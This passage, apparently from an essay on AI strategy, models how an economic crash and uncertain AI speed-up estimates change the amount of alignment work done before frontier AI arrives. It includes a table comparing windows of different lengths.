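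D and v are both very uncertain, but the break-even rule uses only proportions, so a wrong guess about the length of the window often doesn't change the answer. It does when the slowdown arrives late. The table applies the same crash to windows of three lengths, assuming that investment recovers after five years and alignment funding after 28 months.

| Window without a crash | Window with a crash | Change in alignment work |
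|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 8 months | −30% |
| 24 months | 28 months | −18% |
| 72 months | 87 months | +9% |

The net effect therefore depends most on how much of the window is left when the shock begins to slow frontier AI, which nobody knows well. Lorica reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. A gap that would have taken 24 months at the old pace would take 22 months at the low end of that range and 8 at the high end. Cotra and Denain measured a larger speed-up in the fall of OpenAI's pretraining loss. If AI's capabilities had sped up by as much, the same gap would take less than four months, and neither a crash nor a new law would slow frontier AI in time.
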